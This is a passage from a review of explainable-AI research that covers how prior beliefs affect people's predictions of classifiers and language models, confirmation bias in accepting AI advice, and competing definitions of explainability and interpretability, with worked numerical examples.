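A rough calculation separates what participants already knew from what they learned. Suppose prior knowledge alone would let them predict k% of the correct app's decisions, and therefore (100 − k)% of the reversed app's. Suppose also that studying the cases added s points in both experiments. For the alcohol app, k + s = 66 and 100 − k + s = 42, so k is 62 and s is 4. For the chemical app, k is 52 and s is again 4. If these assumptions hold, people learned equally little about both apps, and the higher score for the alcohol app came from prior knowledge. No group saw the decisions without explanations,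 so even the four points may come from seeing the decisions rather than the explanations.

The wording of the explanations made no difference to these predictions. In the first experiment, some participants read counterfactual explanations, such as that an empty stomach would have put a man over the limit, and others read causal ones, such as that his full stomach had kept him under it. Participants rated the counterfactual explanations as more helpful but did not make better predictions after reading them. Another 173 people decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical themselves. Their decisions matched the app's more often after counterfactual explanations. This is useful for someone designing a safety app, but making the same decisions as the app is different from being able to predict its decisions.

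### Comparing a map with one's own

In 2022, Yang and colleagues published a mathematical theory of how prior beliefs influence what people infer from an explanation. According to the theory, people who have no explanation expect an AI system to decide as they would. People who see a saliency map compare it with the maps they would have drawn to justify each possible answer. The more it resembles their own map for an answer, the more they expect the system to have given that answer.

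Let x be an image, c a possible answer and e the saliency map. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a person gives to the system's having answered c is

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) × P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) × P(c′ | x),

where the sum covers all the possible answers. P(c | x) is her expectation before she sees the map. The other term, p(e | c, x), stands for how likely she would have been to give this map as her own reason for answering c:

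p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ(1 − sim)].

Here sim is the similarity between the system's map e and her own map eᴾ. Yang and colleagues calculate it from the values of all the pixels i:

sim = Σ eᵢeᵢᴾ / (√Σ eᵢ² × √Σ (eᵢᴾ)²).

The similarity score is 0 if the two maps highlight entirely different areas and 1 if they have the same pattern. The number λ, which the researchers fit to the data, controls how fast the probability falls as the maps become less alike. They took the exponential form from the psychologist Roger Shepard's work on how people generalize from one thing to similar things.

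The following numbers are invented. A woman sees a photograph of a barn with a weathervane and has to predict whether a classifier labelled it "barn" or "flagpole". She thinks "barn" is 80% likely. Each map has only four patches, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Patch | Classifier's map | Her map for "barn" | Her map for "flagpole" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Roof | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weathervane | 1 | 0 | 1 |
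| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier's map has a similarity of 0.5/(√1.25 × √2) = 0.32 to her map for "barn" and 1/√1.25 = 0.89 to her map for "flagpole". If λ is 3, then p(e | c, x) is 0.386 for "barn" and 2.186 for "flagpole". (These are densities, so they can exceed 1, and only their ratio matters.) Her new probability for "flagpole" is

2.186 × 0.2 / (2.186 × 0.2 + 0.386 × 0.8) = 0.59.

The map has raised her probability for "flagpole" from 20% to 59%. If she had started out 95% sure of "barn", the same map would have raised "flagpole" only from 5% to 23%, and she would still have predicted "barn".

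The theory also implies that a faithful map can mislead. Suppose the classifier answered "flagpole" because of something about the walls and roof, and its map highlights exactly those patches. The map is identical to the one she would have drawn for "barn", so the probability she assigns to "flagpole" falls to about 1%.

### How well the theory predicted people's answers

To test the theory, Yang and colleagues used an image classifier called ResNet-50 and 89 photographs, chosen so that the classifier classified 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. Participants chose between two labels for each photograph, the true one and an alternative. When the classifier was wrong, the alternative was the label it had given.

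One group of 41 people predicted the classifier's answers without maps, which gave the researchers P(c | x). A second group of 46 made the same predictions with maps. Two further groups, of 65 and 72 people, marked the regions that they thought mattered for each label, and the averages of their drawings served as the maps people would have given themselves. The published regression implies these rates of correct prediction:

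| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right (30 images) | 86% | 83% |
| Classifier wrong (59 images) | 33% | 47% |
| All images | 51% | 59% |

Without maps, 73% of people's predictions were that the classifier had chosen the true label, although it had done so for only a third of the photographs. The maps helped people predict the classifier's mistakes, but they still did so slightly less often than the 50% expected by chance, and on 33 of the 89 images the maps made their predictions worse.

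The theory's predictions of how accurate people would be had a rank correlation of 0.86 with their actual accuracy across the images. This is weaker evidence about how people read maps than it sounds, because the theory starts from the first group's guesses, which already differed greatly between images that the classifier got right and those it got wrong. A stricter test is whether the theory improves on those guesses, and it reduced their mean squared error by 0.014 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.024). The maps changed accuracy by 8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 17 points, so the guesses alone must have had a mean squared error of about 0.08² + 0.17² = 0.035. By this estimate, comparing the maps with people's drawings removed roughly 40% of the error, though the interval allows for much less.

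### Examples that confirm and maps that correct

An earlier experiment by the same group tested whether a computer could choose explanations that change what people expect. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, built a simulated learner from a modified copy of the classifier. Their program looked through the classifier's training images for sets of examples from which the learner would infer the classifier's answer. The better a set worked on the learner, the more likely the program was to show it to people:

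P(choosing the set) ∝ P(learner gives the classifier's answer | set, image).

For the barn, a participant might see two other barns and two flagpoles, all with saliency maps. The 76 people who received no explanation correctly predicted the classifier's answer 49.8% of the time, compared with 55.0% for the 66 who received the chosen examples and maps. With the explanations, participants' accuracy rose from 32.5% to 44.0% when the classifier was wrong but fell from 85.3% to 78.9% when it was right.

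The experiment's 12 other conditions separated the effects of examples and maps. The maps accounted for the improvement in predicting the classifier's mistakes. Well-chosen examples had no clear effect on predicting mistakes, but they helped people predict the classifier when it was right, especially for categories they knew little about, such as similar breeds of dog. The examples therefore mostly confirmed what people would have guessed if they had known the categories better. The maps did more to correct wrong expectations, by showing that the classifier was relying on something odd.

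The maps may have worked partly by making participants more suspicious of the classifier in general. With the full explanation, the odds that a participant predicted the true label fell by 35% when the classifier was right and by 39% when it was wrong. Participants expected mistakes more often but were hardly better at telling which images the classifier had got wrong. In the 2022 study, the odds fell by about 20% when the classifier was right and 44% when it was wrong, which suggests that those participants learned something about particular images.

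### People's own choices and the machine's

People may predict that a classifier will give the true label because they think classifiers are good at recognizing barns, not because they project their own beliefs onto it. The 2021 experiment offers some evidence for projection, because people were more likely to expect the right answer for categories they knew well. But they could also have assumed that pictures that are easy for people are easy for machines. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people tend to overestimate AI systems' performance relative to their own. They also expected a system's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not.

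*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) avoided this difficulty by using questions that have no right answer. Participants made choices about taking risks, waiting for money, sharing money and playing strategic games. Then they predicted what the language model GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if they came close. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to the model's. Each participant's predictions also leaned towards their own choices. A general belief that AI systems are accurate cannot explain this.

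He and colleagues describe the two tendencies with one formula. With its terms rearranged, it is

prediction = average human choice + ρ × (own choice − average) + r × (model's choice − average).

Someone with correct beliefs would have ρ = 0 and r = 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people invest €50 of €100 on average, the model invests €80, and a cautious woman would invest €30. If her ρ is 0.4 and her r is 0.3, she predicts that the model will invest 50 + 0.4 × (30 − 50) + 0.3 × (80 − 50) = €51. If she let it invest for her, it would invest €29 more than she expected.

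People with more experience of such models projected about as much as people with less, and predicted no more accurately. Participants also projected onto other people to a similar degree, which fits Yang and colleagues' claim that people treat an AI system as they treat other agents. The experiment included no explanations, so it confirms only the first half of their theory.

### What people ask for when they are surprised

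If people expect a system to decide as they would, a surprising output might call for a different kind of explanation from an expected one. Riveiro (2024), in *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies*, summarizes two studies she did with Serge Thill. In the first, from 2021, they predicted that a factual explanation would serve people best when an output was correct, and a counterfactual one when it was wrong. For example, a program might file an article about a football club's finances under "business" when the reader expected "sport". A factual explanation names the words that led to "business", while a counterfactual one describes what would have led to "sport". The prediction follows naturally from Miller's finding that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. Riveiro reports that the prediction was supported for correct outputs but not for wrong ones.

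Riveiro and Thill (2022), in *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, asked people what they wanted to know about a program that classifies texts. One group chose from a list, and another group of 55 people answered in their own words. When the output matched their expectations, most wanted no explanation, and the rest generally wanted a factual one. When it didn't match, people wanted different things, but they most often asked how the system works.

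One reason may be that a surprise can show a person that her whole picture of the system is wrong, so hearing about one alternative output is not enough. But these answers are about what people want, and in Hase and Bansal's study, people's ratings did not predict what helped them. An account of how the system works would therefore need its own test of whether it helps people predict what the system does.

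### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain themselves in sentences, which people may find easier to use than maps. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people a model's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one. For example, one pair of questions was whether a cheetah could outrun a car and whether it could outrun a sports car. The instructions told participants to predict the model's answer rather than give their own. Participants predicted first without the model's explanation and then with it.

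The explanations improved people's predictions, but how much depended on how the second question differed from the first. Hong and Roth ran the same test with two language models instead of people. The explanations improved the weaker model's predictions by about 31 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 15, partly because the stronger model already predicted well without them. A small gain among human participants may likewise mean only that they could already guess the answer.

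An explanation can pass this test without being faithful. If the model writes that cheetahs reach 100 km/h and cars go faster, a reader learns which facts it accepts and can predict its answer about sports cars, whatever computation produced the first answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tested whether people understood something closer to the computation. Participants read the step-by-step text that a model writes before it answers and had to identify which steps had influenced later ones. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The texts were fluent, so readers probably connected the steps as they would in something a person had written.

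Using language models in place of people makes such tests cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the models can bypass the explanations. A model that predicts the answer without using the explanation gives no evidence that a person would learn anything from the explanation.

### The cost of a surprising explanation

People can learn from an explanation that differs from what they expected. Saliency maps that highlighted odd features helped them predict mistakes they would otherwise have missed. But the maps also led them to expect mistakes where there were none, since a classifier can rely on odd features and still be right.

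Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the system is wrong. In both image studies it was wrong about two thirds of the time, far more often than any system people would want to use. If people reacted the same way to a classifier that was right 90% of the time, the rates from the 2021 study by Yang and colleagues imply that they would predict its answers correctly 0.9 × 85.3 + 0.1 × 32.5 = 80.0% of the time without explanations, and 0.9 × 78.9 + 0.1 × 44.0 = 75.4% with them. Explanations would improve predictions overall only if the classifier was right less than about 64% of the time, or about 82% using the rates from the 2022 study. People might become less suspicious of a system that was usually right, but neither study tested this.

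Other experiments suggest similar problems. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites one in which implausible explanations, compared with plausible ones, led people to underestimate an image classifier's accuracy. It also cites one on share prices in which explanations made people better at judging whether a system's outputs were correct, so the effect varies with the task. Explanations can also mislead people about the world. In two experiments from 2022, counterfactual explanations of an AI system's predictions changed people's beliefs about real causes, although the system had only found correlations.

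For an auditor looking for errors, a few false alarms are acceptable if she finds more errors. But if a doctor's system were right 90% of the time, then at the 2021 rates, explanations would give her about five extra false alarms for every extra mistake she caught.

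## Prior beliefs and which explanations people accept

A false alarm does harm only if a doctor acts on it. Testing whether people can predict a system's recommendations does not measure whether they will act on them, because someone can know what a system will recommend and still refuse to do it. In other experiments, researchers therefore measure acceptance by asking people how much they trust a system, counting how often they follow its advice, or checking whether they change their own answers after seeing that advice.

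### Earlier experiments

Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (2001), in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, found that experts tended to reject learned rules that conflicted with medical knowledge, as one would expect from Miller's criterion. The experts may also have had good reason to reject them, since a rule like the one about asthma can fit the data and still be dangerous to act on.

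People can accept an explanation without accepting the model it describes. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro and colleagues showed people that the wolf classifier relied on snow. People accepted this odd explanation and rightly trusted the classifier less. In *How do I fool you?* (2020), by contrast, Lakkaraju and Bastani showed users explanations that left out features they would object to, although the model relied on those features. Users trusted the model more, wrongly accepting both the explanations and the model.

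Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) found in *Expl(AI)ned* that explanations led users to revise their beliefs unevenly, in favour of what they already thought. An example with invented numbers shows how this confirmation bias can mislead someone. A loan officer puts the odds that long loans are riskier at 2 to 1. She reads two equally strong explanations, one that supports this belief and one that contradicts it. If each should change her odds by a factor of 3, the two should cancel out and leave her odds at 2 to 1. But if she multiplies her odds by 3 for the supporting explanation and divides them by only 1.5 for the other, they become 2 × 3 / 1.5 = 4 to 1. Her confidence has risen from 67% to 80%, even though the evidence was evenly balanced.

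### When the AI agrees and when it disagrees

In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, participants answer a question, see the AI's answer, usually with an explanation, and then answer again.

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each participant judged 15 students using a table of each student's grades, family background and debts. An AI also made a prediction for each student and was right about 11 of the 15. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw which features had counted for or against it.

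In *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), 124 people classified three short news items as politically left, centre or right. They then saw a label from the language model GPT-4o, with a reason given in either one sentence or three points. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) gave 81 people eight descriptions of symptoms, each with three possible diagnoses. After choosing a diagnosis, participants heard a recommendation and a short reason for it. The researchers arranged for the recommendation to match each participant's choice four times and differ from it four times.

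| Experiment | Task | Changed their answer when the AI agreed | Adopted the AI's answer when it disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillner and colleagues | Predicting who drops out | About 1% | 43% |
| Wang and colleagues | Classifying news | About 1% | 29% |
| Röthlingshöfer and colleagues | Choosing a diagnosis | About 1% | 46% |

People often accepted advice that contradicted an answer they had just given, so acceptance does not require prior agreement. It is harder to say how much agreement helps. The figures in the third column are low because people had no reason to change an answer the AI had just confirmed. It would be better to compare against people who had not yet formed an opinion. Spillner and colleagues tested 150 people who saw the AI's prediction from the start, but left them out of this analysis.

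An experiment with mental-health professionals and students, which Röthlingshöfer and colleagues summarize, provides more direct evidence. Participants made a preliminary diagnosis and then saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI. They found the recommendation more trustworthy, and accepted it more often, when it matched their diagnosis.

All these experiments compare the AI's answer with the participant's, but none isolates cases where the answers match and the reasons differ. For example, a participant might expect a student to drop out because of unpaid fees, then read that the AI predicts this because of the student's age. She agrees with the prediction but may find the explanation absurd. The demand that explanations fit prior beliefs is mainly about such cases.

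### Explanations that people barely read

Spillner and colleagues originally set out to study how the format of an explanation affects trust. To check whether participants were paying attention, they hid an instruction in one explanation that told them to choose the plainly wrong option. Of the participants who saw this explanation and had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction.

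The researchers first suspected that these people were not taking the task seriously. But participants who decided within two seconds of seeing the AI's prediction were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who took more than 20 seconds. More likely, people missed the instruction because it appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with every participant's first choice. Over the whole experiment, people spent about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with them. In the diagnosis experiment, the second decision took an estimated 2.6 seconds after agreement and 4.7 seconds after disagreement.

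People who already agree with a conclusion may accept an explanation of it without examining the explanation closely. A loan applicant who expected a refusal might not notice that the bank's letter gives someone else's income. The system's designer therefore could not judge the explanation's quality from the applicant's acceptance.

The same habit is riskier when the person and the system make the same mistake. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe a study of pathologists who estimated what percentage of a tissue sample was tumour. When the AI repeated a pathologist's wrong estimate, it reinforced the error, which the researchers call "false confirmation". Oddly, time pressure weakened the effect.

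### Confidence after a second opinion

The diagnosis experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 1 to 7. After the AI agreed, average confidence rose from 4.46 to 5.42. After it disagreed, confidence fell only from 4.42 to 4.34. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues take this as a clear sign of confirmation bias. They argue that someone who weighed both kinds of advice equally would lose about as much confidence after disagreement as she gained after agreement.

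The small average drop combines two groups, as they point out. Participants who kept their diagnosis became less confident in it. Those who switched were rating a different answer, and were slightly more confident in it than they had been in their first. Even someone with no bias at all could show this overall pattern. Suppose a woman gives her first diagnosis a probability of 60% and each of the other two 20%. She thinks the AI picks the right diagnosis 70% of the time and each wrong one 15% of the time. If the AI agrees with her, Bayes' rule gives her diagnosis a probability of

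0.6 × 0.7 / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.15) = 87.5%.

If the AI recommends one of the others, she should switch to it, because its probability is now

0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.15) = 54%.

The user's confidence in the answer she gives rises by about 28 points when the advice agrees with her and falls by only 6 when it disagrees, although she weighs the advice correctly both times.

To allow for such switches, Röthlingshöfer and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the cases in which participants kept their diagnosis. The difference between agreement and disagreement was about as large as before. After disagreement, these participants lowered their confidence by 0.36 points, much less than the 0.96 points that people gained after agreement. This could be confirmation bias. But the people who kept their diagnosis were probably those who trusted the AI least, so they had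 less reason to react to its recommendations. To tell which, the researchers would need to know how reliable each participant thought the AI was.

Confirmation bias may still have played a part, and participants had no way of knowing that agreement was not evidence of a correct diagnosis. The researchers' program decided by a virtual coin toss whether the recommendation would agree with them, regardless of which diagnosis fitted the symptoms. The researchers also did not score the diagnoses as right or wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether the advice led to better choices.

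The study mainly tested whether a human-sounding voice would make people more receptive. One voice breathed audibly and hesitated, while the other was flat and mechanical. Participants rated the human-sounding voice as more trustworthy, but the voice had no significant effect on their diagnoses, their confidence or the time they took. An explanation that people rate as more trustworthy therefore does not necessarily change what they do.

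### Firm beliefs and weak ones

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, measured smaller changes of mind. They asked 304 people to judge 12 factual claims and 12 opinions by moving a slider between 0% and 100%, before and after reading a message from an AI. Participants couldn't leave the slider at 50%, so they always had to take a side. The main measure was

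belief shift = a × (rating after − rating before),

where a is 1 if the AI supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. A positive shift means that the person moved towards the AI's position, even if she stayed on her own side.

The more strongly people held a belief, the less they revised it and the less often they changed sides. Some of this would happen even without bias. Evidence that divides the odds of a claim by 3 should reduce a belief of 60% to 33%, which means changing sides, but a belief of 95% only to 86%. An unbiased person with a firm belief will therefore look stubborn if a researcher counts only changes of side.

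Participants got the AI's position wrong in about 10% of cases, and those who had been less certain at the start did so more often. If confirmation bias made people misread messages that contradicted them, those with the firmest beliefs should have misread the most. Misreading explains some of the cases in which people seemed to react against the AI. They moved away from its actual position in 19% of cases, but away from the position they thought it had taken in only 12%.

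The messages were answers and arguments about the claims, not explanations of how a model worked. They are still relevant because a user who reads an AI's reasons for calling a claim false has to evaluate the same kind of text.

Two other experiments tested for effects of participants' existing views or knowledge and found none. Wang and colleagues found no significant link between participants' political leaning and how they classified the news items, but only 21 of the 124 participants were Republicans. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), a fact-checking experiment with 208 people, familiarity with the claims did not affect the results. However, the researchers had replaced claims that seemed too familiar in a pilot study, which made such an effect less likely to appear. Someone can also be familiar with a claim without having a view on whether it is true.

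### Explanations that change how often people follow advice

Some explanations made people more willing to give up their own answers. The experiment on student dropout tested three formats that showed the same kind of information. The odds that participants would switch to the AI's prediction when it differed from their own were 6.5 times as high with a written explanation as with none, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart. Highlighting the important features in the table had no clear effect.

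These figures are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 22 for the written explanation. The groups also differed in more than format. The groups with text and charts took part in a second round, which used a real statistical model. In the first round, the AI was a script with preset answers, and the researchers derived the highlighting from those answers, so it didn't describe any model.

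In the news experiment, people changed 37 of 186 classifications after a three-point reason and 14 of 186 after a one-sentence reason. GPT-4o had produced the two versions separately and labelled eight of the 60 articles differently between them, but people still changed more classifications after three-point reasons when the researchers excluded those articles.

Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a system that suggests changes to hospital shift plans, such as giving a nurse the day off when too many people are on duty. Nurses and shift planners generally liked its short explanations, but the explanations had no significant effect on whether they accepted the suggestions or how confident they were in their decisions.

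The fact-checking experiment had a similar result. Participants saw a claim, an AI's verdict on it and how certain the AI was. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. They used it 58% of the time when an explanation justified the verdict, 52% when it explained why the AI was more or less certain, and 54% when they saw no real explanation. These differences could easily be due to chance.

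Familiarity with AI may matter more than the explanation. In the dropout experiment, written explanations were especially persuasive to participants who had no experience with AI, while experienced participants remained more sceptical. Spillner and colleagues could not tell whether experienced participants had learned to read explanations better or only to distrust them.

### Acceptance and better decisions

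Accepting more advice helps only if people accept more good advice than bad. In the dropout experiment, when the AI disagreed with participants, they adopted its prediction 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%. But always copying the AI would have given 73% accuracy, so people gained nothing by combining its predictions with their own judgment.

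The written explanations persuaded people without AI experience the most and helped them the least in telling good advice from bad. When the AI disagreed with them, these people adopted 77% of its correct predictions and 73% of its wrong ones. Spillner and colleagues looked at these subgroups only after seeing their data and did not test them formally, so the result needs repeating.

A good decision is harder to define for political news. Wang and colleagues used the political leaning of each article's publisher as a reference, but acknowledged that readers can reasonably disagree with it. Participants' agreement with the reference rose from 68% to 76% when GPT-4o's label matched it, and fell from 26% to 18% when the label did not. These changes cancelled out, so overall agreement stayed at 47%. Yet confidence rose almost equally in both cases, by 0.46 and 0.45 points on a seven-point scale.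 Some of that rise may have come from rereading the article, since the study had no group that reread it without the AI.

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, studied internal coherence, the agreement between two explanations of the same claim, rather than agreement with what the reader believes. They asked 213 people to judge eight claims about COVID-19. One explanation discussed the claim's language, such as whether it was emotional or factual, and the other discussed who had made the claim and where. Some groups saw both. The researchers called the explanations "aligned" if they agreed about whether the claim was true and "misaligned" if they conflicted.

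| What participants saw | Correct judgments | Rated usefulness (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 58% | – |
| Explanation of the language | 73% | 4.4 |
| Explanation of the source | 71% | 4.6 |
| Both, in agreement | 85% | 5.7 |
| Both, in conflict | 61% | 4.8 |

People who saw conflicting explanations were no better at judging the claims than people who saw none. But they rated the explanations as more useful than people who saw only one did, so ratings were again a poor guide to what helped.

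Participants' score of 85% when the two explanations agreed depends on those explanations having been correct. GPT-4o wrote the explanations and also gave a verdict on each claim. In the tests from which Gong and colleagues chose their material, its verdict was correct for only 44% of the claims on which its explanations agreed, compared with 87% where they conflicted. Agreement was therefore no sign that the explanations were true. The participants' high score suggests that the researchers chose, by chance or deliberately, claims for which the explanations were correct.

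Conflicting explanations also let prior beliefs influence the outcome more. According to the researchers' qualitative analysis, some participants used the conflict to reinforce what they already believed, while others examined both explanations more critically and wanted further evidence. These mixed responses do not show that conflicting explanations generally make confirmation bias worse.

Participants in the fact-checking experiment were better at telling good advice from bad than those in the dropout experiment. They used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was correct and 36% of the time when it was not, a gap of 38 points, compared with 14 in the dropout experiment. The two gaps are not strictly comparable, because fact-checking participants who distrusted a verdict could choose to do more research instead of committing to the opposite answer.

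These participants could also open two documents on which the AI had based its verdict. For example, one claim was that windmills never produce as much energy as it takes to build them. According to one of the documents for that claim, a windmill on a good site could produce that much within three years. About two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. They said they had used this evidence in 68% of their decisions, more often than the explanations or their own knowledge. Every group had access to the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the documents improved people's decisions.

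Participants' comments suggest that the documents helped some of them notice that an explanation did not match the evidence and conclude that the AI had made a mistake. A refused applicant could do the same if the bank sent her the income and debts it had on record along with its reasons. Without that record, she can compare the bank's explanation only with what she already believes about her finances and about banks.

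## Explainability and interpretability

When a bank in the United States refuses someone credit, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires it to give its principal reasons and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report published by NIST, starts from rules like this one because engineers have to turn them into software requirements. These requirements usually use the words "explainable" and "interpretable", which have no settled meanings. A bank that orders an "interpretable" system might get a model its staff can read, a summary of what each decision means for the customer, or a separate program that simplifies the model's calculations.

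### Competing definitions

Some researchers treat "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms. Miller does, and Doshi-Velez and Kim come close. Broniatowski quotes their 2017 definition of interpretability as the ability to explain or present output in terms a human can understand.

Others distinguish explainability from interpretability, but in different ways. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, sees a "chasm" between explaining a black box, a model whose workings people cannot follow, and using a model that was interpretable from the start. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks are already explainable, but that the explanations are hard to understand. Fleisher defines both terms by what stakeholders understand, where a stakeholder is anyone who builds, uses or is affected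 by the system.

| Source | A system is interpretable if | A system is explainable if | Does the definition mention the user's knowledge or beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | it can explain or present its output in understandable terms | (explaining is part of being interpretable) | No, only "a human" |
| Rudin | its form makes it useful to someone or obeys knowledge of the domain | a second model, made afterwards, explains it | No, only knowledge of the domain |
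| Broniatowski | a person can draw meaning from its output for a particular use | someone can describe the mechanism behind its output | Yes: background knowledge, goals and values |
| Erasmus and colleagues | someone can turn an explanation of it into a more understandable one | a scientific explanation of it exists | Indirectly, through what the user finds understandable |
| Fleisher | a given stakeholder can understand it well enough | it comes with a method that lets the stakeholder understand why it made a decision | Indirectly, through the choice of stakeholder |

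Rudin, Broniatowski and Fleisher would describe even the simple loan formula differently. Suppose the bank publishes the whole formula without further explanation. For Rudin, the model is interpretable, and there is no black box to explain. For Broniatowski, the formula explains a refusal but doesn't provide an interpretation to an applicant who cannot use it. Taken literally, Fleisher's definitions make the model interpretable to anyone who can use the formula but not explainable, because no separate explanation method comes with it. That result is odd, and Fleisher could avoid it by letting a readable model count as its own explanation.

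ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, uses the words in yet another way. It lists both "inherently interpretable components" and "post hoc interpretation" as technical approaches towards explainability. Explainability is therefore the general aim and an interpretable model is one way to reach it, whereas Rudin treats the two as competing approaches. The specification also distinguishes the objectives of users, developers, auditors and people subject to a system's decisions, and includes the audience's expertise among the properties of an explanation need.

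None of the definitions in the table requires an explanation to agree with what the user believes. The annex on limitations in ISO/IEC's March 2025 draft has entries on excessive persuasion and confirmation bias. Molnar and the *Fact Sheets* cite confirmation bias as a reason for explanations to agree with the user's beliefs, but the draft treats it as a concern.

### The engine light and its meaning

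Broniatowski distinguishes between explaining a system's output and interpreting it. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced the output, regardless of what it means to anyone, and mostly helps people who have to repair or improve the system. An interpretation gives the output's bottom-line meaning to someone with a decision to make. In Broniatowski's example, a car's "check engine" light comes on. The explanation might be that the car's software detected an irregular flow of fuel, while the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

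He bases the distinction on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory of memory and decision-making. According to the theory, people store information in several forms at once, including a verbatim representation that keeps the exact details and a gist that keeps only what matters. They form the gist alongside the details instead of deriving it from them, and they prefer to decide using the least precise gist that still separates the options. The simplest gists distinguish some from none, and slightly more precise ones distinguish more from less. People turn to exact numbers when these gists don't separate the options.

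Forming a good gist takes knowledge. Broniatowski imagines several programs that detect malicious accounts, in a task where malicious and legitimate accounts are equally common. One is right 52.4% of the time and another 26.7%. A novice who compares the numbers prefers the first. An expert sees that the first does hardly better than a coin toss, while the second would be right 73.3% of the time if its answers were reversed. A third program has perfect precision, meaning every account it flagged was malicious. This impresses the novice, but the expert finds the score "too good to be true" and suspects a fault.

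In Broniatowski's account, therefore, people need prior beliefs as background knowledge to interpret an output, but the output does not have to agree with those beliefs. The expert can recognize the perfect score as suspicious only because it conflicts with what she expects of such programs.

A user's values also affect whether they follow a model's advice. Suppose a model gives a patient's sore throat a 5% to 10% chance of being bacterial and advises against antibiotics. An explanation would list the patient's symptoms, multiply each by its weight and add up the results. An interpretation would be that antibiotics almost certainly won't help, may have unpleasant side effects, and could harm other people by making bacteria resistant. A doctor might accept all of this and still prescribe antibiotics to an especially vulnerable patient as a precaution.

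Broniatowski also discusses the asthma rule, although he describes the model as predicting readmission rather than death. He thinks seeing the rule might help someone debug the model or decide whether to trust it, but might not tell a doctor how to treat a particular patient. He adds that only readers with considerable medical knowledge would notice that anything was wrong. An interpretation in his sense would have to connect the score with its purpose, for instance by warning that a low score does not mean this patient would be safe at home. That warning agrees with what doctors believe about asthma, but nobody could have written it without first finding the asthma rule, which is part of the explanation.

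The engine light has a similar weakness. Broniatowski notes that it can come on because of an electrical fault in the sensor, and that a mechanic needs a diagnostic code to tell this from a real engine problem. The driver's interpretation is still sensible, because the mechanic will check. But a doctor who reads "low risk, treat at home" may have nobody to check that result. Giving users the meaning without the mechanism is safe only if someone else examines the mechanism.

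The psychological theory also has more evidence behind it than its application to AI does. As evidence that interpretation and explanation differ in this way for machine-learning systems, Broniatowski cites preliminary data from a 2020 study he co-authored.

### Building domain knowledge into the model

Rudin wants people who make high-stakes decisions to use models whose workings can be inspected. Her paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* defines an interpretable model as one that is usually restricted in form so that it is "either useful to someone" or conforms to "structural knowledge of the domain". Because either condition is enough, a model could qualify by conforming to domain knowledge even if nobody could follow its calculations.

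*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which builds on this definition, adds the missing requirement that the constraints make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. A constraint might limit the number of features, impose a law of physics, or favour certain variables. Researchers may need several rounds of work with experts in the field to find the right constraints.

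One of the listed constraints is monotonicity, which allows a prediction to move in only one direction as a feature increases. If a is a patient's age and x stands for everything else about her, a risk that never falls with age satisfies

f(a′, x) ≥ f(a, x) whenever a′ > a.

In an invented example, 6% of pneumonia patients in their fifties die, 9% in their sixties, 8% in their seventies and 14% in their eighties. An unconstrained model gives patients in their seventies a lower risk than those in their sixties. In a monotonic model, predicted risk can't fall with age, so if the groups are equally large, the monotonic model with the smallest squared error gives both groups 8.5%. If the dip was due to chance, this constraint probably makes the model more accurate as well as easier to believe. But hospitals may have watched patients over seventy more closely, in which case the dip is a real effect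 of care, like the asthma pattern, and the constraint hides it.

This approach also builds beliefs into the model during training, as in Molnar's example of house prices, but here they are experts' beliefs about the world. The person who receives an explanation may not share them. For example, a model consistent with everything bankers know about lending will still surprise an applicant who thinks that heavy use of credit raises her score.

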